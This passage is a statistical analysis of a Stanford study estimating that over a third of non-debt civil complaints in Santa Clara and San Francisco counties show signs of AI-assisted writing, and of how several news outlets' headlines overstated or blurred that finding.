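The exclusion also doesn't protect the figure from every change in the mix of cases. If the researchers identified debt suits only by the cover-sheet box for collections cases under the dollar limit, the higher limit in 2026 would have moved some suits out of the non-debt group. Suppose the 1,000 complaints included 20 such suits, all written without AI. The 245 AI-assisted complaints would be 34% of 720 non-debt complaints under the old limit and 35% of 700 under the new one, so the rule change would raise the share by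 a point. Using both collections boxes to identify debt suits would avoid this.

A change in the share of plaintiffs who represent themselves can have a larger effect. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that in 89 federal districts, cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, grew from 22,234 to 41,377 by fiscal year 2025. Cases in which every party had a lawyer grew from 169,308 to 205,232, so the self-represented share rose from 11.6% to 16.8%.

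If the same shift happened among Santa Clara plaintiffs, and the share of complaints showing signs of AI stayed at 72% for self-represented plaintiffs and 33% for attorneys, the total would rise from 37.5% to 39.5%. A larger share of the court's caseload would be AI-assisted, but this would not be evidence that either group had become more likely to use AI.

### Do the results by filer fit the headline?

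The Santa Clara results for self-represented plaintiffs and attorneys offer a check on the county total, because the total has to lie between them. The same weighted average, solved for the self-represented share of complaints, gives:

self-represented share = (total − attorney rate) / (self-represented rate − attorney rate)

A total of 35%, a self-represented rate of 72% and an attorney rate of 33% imply a self-represented share of 2/39, or about 5%. That share depends almost entirely on rounding. Focal News gives the attorney rate as "about one-third", and the total could be anything from just over 33% to the high thirties. The table shows the self-represented share for each combination.

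| Attorney rate | Total of 34% | Total of 35% | Total of 37% | Total of 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 33% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 35% | Impossible | 0% | 5% | 11% |

The results vary so much because the calculation starts from the small difference between the total and the attorney rate. When the attorney rate is 33%, each additional percentage point in the total adds about 2.6 points to the implied self-represented share. The 72% matters much less, since changing it to 68% or 76% moves the 5% result by less than a point.

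A count of Santa Clara plaintiffs without lawyers would show which combination is closest. Federal data provide only a loose comparison. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* puts the self-represented share in the 89 federal districts between 9.5% and 12.1% in every year from 2005 to 2022. If Santa Clara's share were 11%, the total would be about 37%. At the 2025 federal share of 16.8%, it would be nearly 40%. Both totals are "more than a third", though a writer might describe the second as "almost 40%". The federal shares also count defendants without lawyers, so the share for plaintiffs alone is lower.

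The check requires the share of non-debt complaints filed by self-represented plaintiffs, which is higher than their share of all complaints. Suppose 300 of 1,000 complaints are debt suits, and self-represented plaintiffs file 70 of the complaints but none of the debt suits. They then account for 7% of all complaints but 10% of the non-debt ones. A court's overall figure would therefore be too low to use here.

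Including debt suits would also change the comparison between lawyers and people who represent themselves. In the same example, lawyers file 630 non-debt complaints, and about 208 of them (33%) show signs of AI. Adding 300 debt complaints with no signs of AI lowers the attorney rate to 22%. The self-represented rate stays at 72%, so the gap between the two groups widens from 39 points to about 50. The statement that about a third of attorney complaints show signs of AI may need the same qualifier as the headline.

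The reported attorney rate appears to leave out debt suits. If it covered all 930 attorney complaints and no debt complaint contained AI text, about 307 of the 630 non-debt attorney complaints would have signs of AI. Adding another 50 from self-represented plaintiffs would bring the share of all non-debt complaints with signs of AI to 51%, and the researchers would surely have reported "more than half" instead of "more than a third". This reasoning works only if debt complaints contain much less AI text than lawyers' other complaints. If the two rates are similar, including debt suits would barely change the attorney figure, and readers could not tell from the total whether that figure included them.

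### How Stanford and the press worded the finding

The accounts of the study differ in which cases and places they attach to the figure.

| Account | Figure given | Place named | Debt exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, subheading | "A Third of Cases" | None | Not mentioned |
| Stanford HAI, summary | More than a third of "examined" complaints | Santa Clara | Not mentioned |
| KQED, headline | None | Bay Area | Not mentioned |
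| KQED, opening paragraph | More than a third of civil lawsuits | Santa Clara and San Francisco | Stated |
| Focal News, headline | "Over a Third" | Bay Area | Not mentioned |
| Focal News, opening paragraph | More than one-third of civil lawsuits | Santa Clara and San Francisco | Stated |
| Cedar News, text | 19% and 72% of self-represented complaints | Santa Clara | Stated |

Stanford's own article has the broadest wording. Its subheading, "A Third of Cases", doesn't specify a county, year or type of case, and the sentence below it introduces findings from four state courts, so someone skimming could easily conclude that a third of cases in all four showed signs of AI. The summary higher up is more precisely worded. Its word "examined" is accurate whether or not the researchers examined debt complaints, but readers can't tell from it that a large group of suits might be missing.

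KQED's headline gives no number, and its article states the exclusion in the line under the headline and again in the first paragraph. Focal News puts the number in its headline but mentions the exclusion only in the text, so anyone who reads only the headline sees a claim about all civil suits. With the illustrative 30% debt share and no AI use in debt complaints, that claim would be about ten percentage points too high.

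The short version in Cedar News mentions the exclusion but omits the overall share, so readers will probably connect the exclusion with the 72%, which it barely changes. The headline also refers to more "people" using AI, although the study counted complaints, and one law firm can file hundreds.

The result comes from two counties, but "Bay Area" usually refers to nine. If the two counties had a third of the region's non-debt complaints and an AI share of 35%, and the share elsewhere were 20%, the regional share would be 25%. The share in the other seven counties could also be higher, but applying the result to the whole region in a headline means assuming that they are much like these two.

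Even the two-county wording leaves San Francisco's own AI share uncertain if the figure pools both counties. If Santa Clara supplied 60% of the complaints and had an AI share of 35%, San Francisco's AI share could be as low as 31% with the pooled figure still above a third. If Santa Clara's AI share were instead 38%, San Francisco's could be just over 26%.

An accurate one-sentence version is: "Stanford researchers estimate that more than a third of the non-debt civil complaints filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, up to the time of the study, show signs of AI-assisted writing." This wording specifies the documents, the counties and the exclusion of debt-collection cases, and "estimate" and "signs" show that the researchers inferred AI use from the text.

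It is inaccurate to say "AI wrote more than a third of Bay Area lawsuits this year." The figure excludes debt-collection suits and seven of the Bay Area's counties, and it counts lawsuits that show signs of AI assistance, which doesn't mean AI wrote them.

The one-quarter figure for all civil lawsuits in the two counties is an illustration, so it would be inaccurate to report it as a finding. It assumes that debt suits are 30% of complaints and that none of them contains AI text. If debt suits were 15% of complaints and a fifth of them had AI help, the all-case share would be almost 33%.
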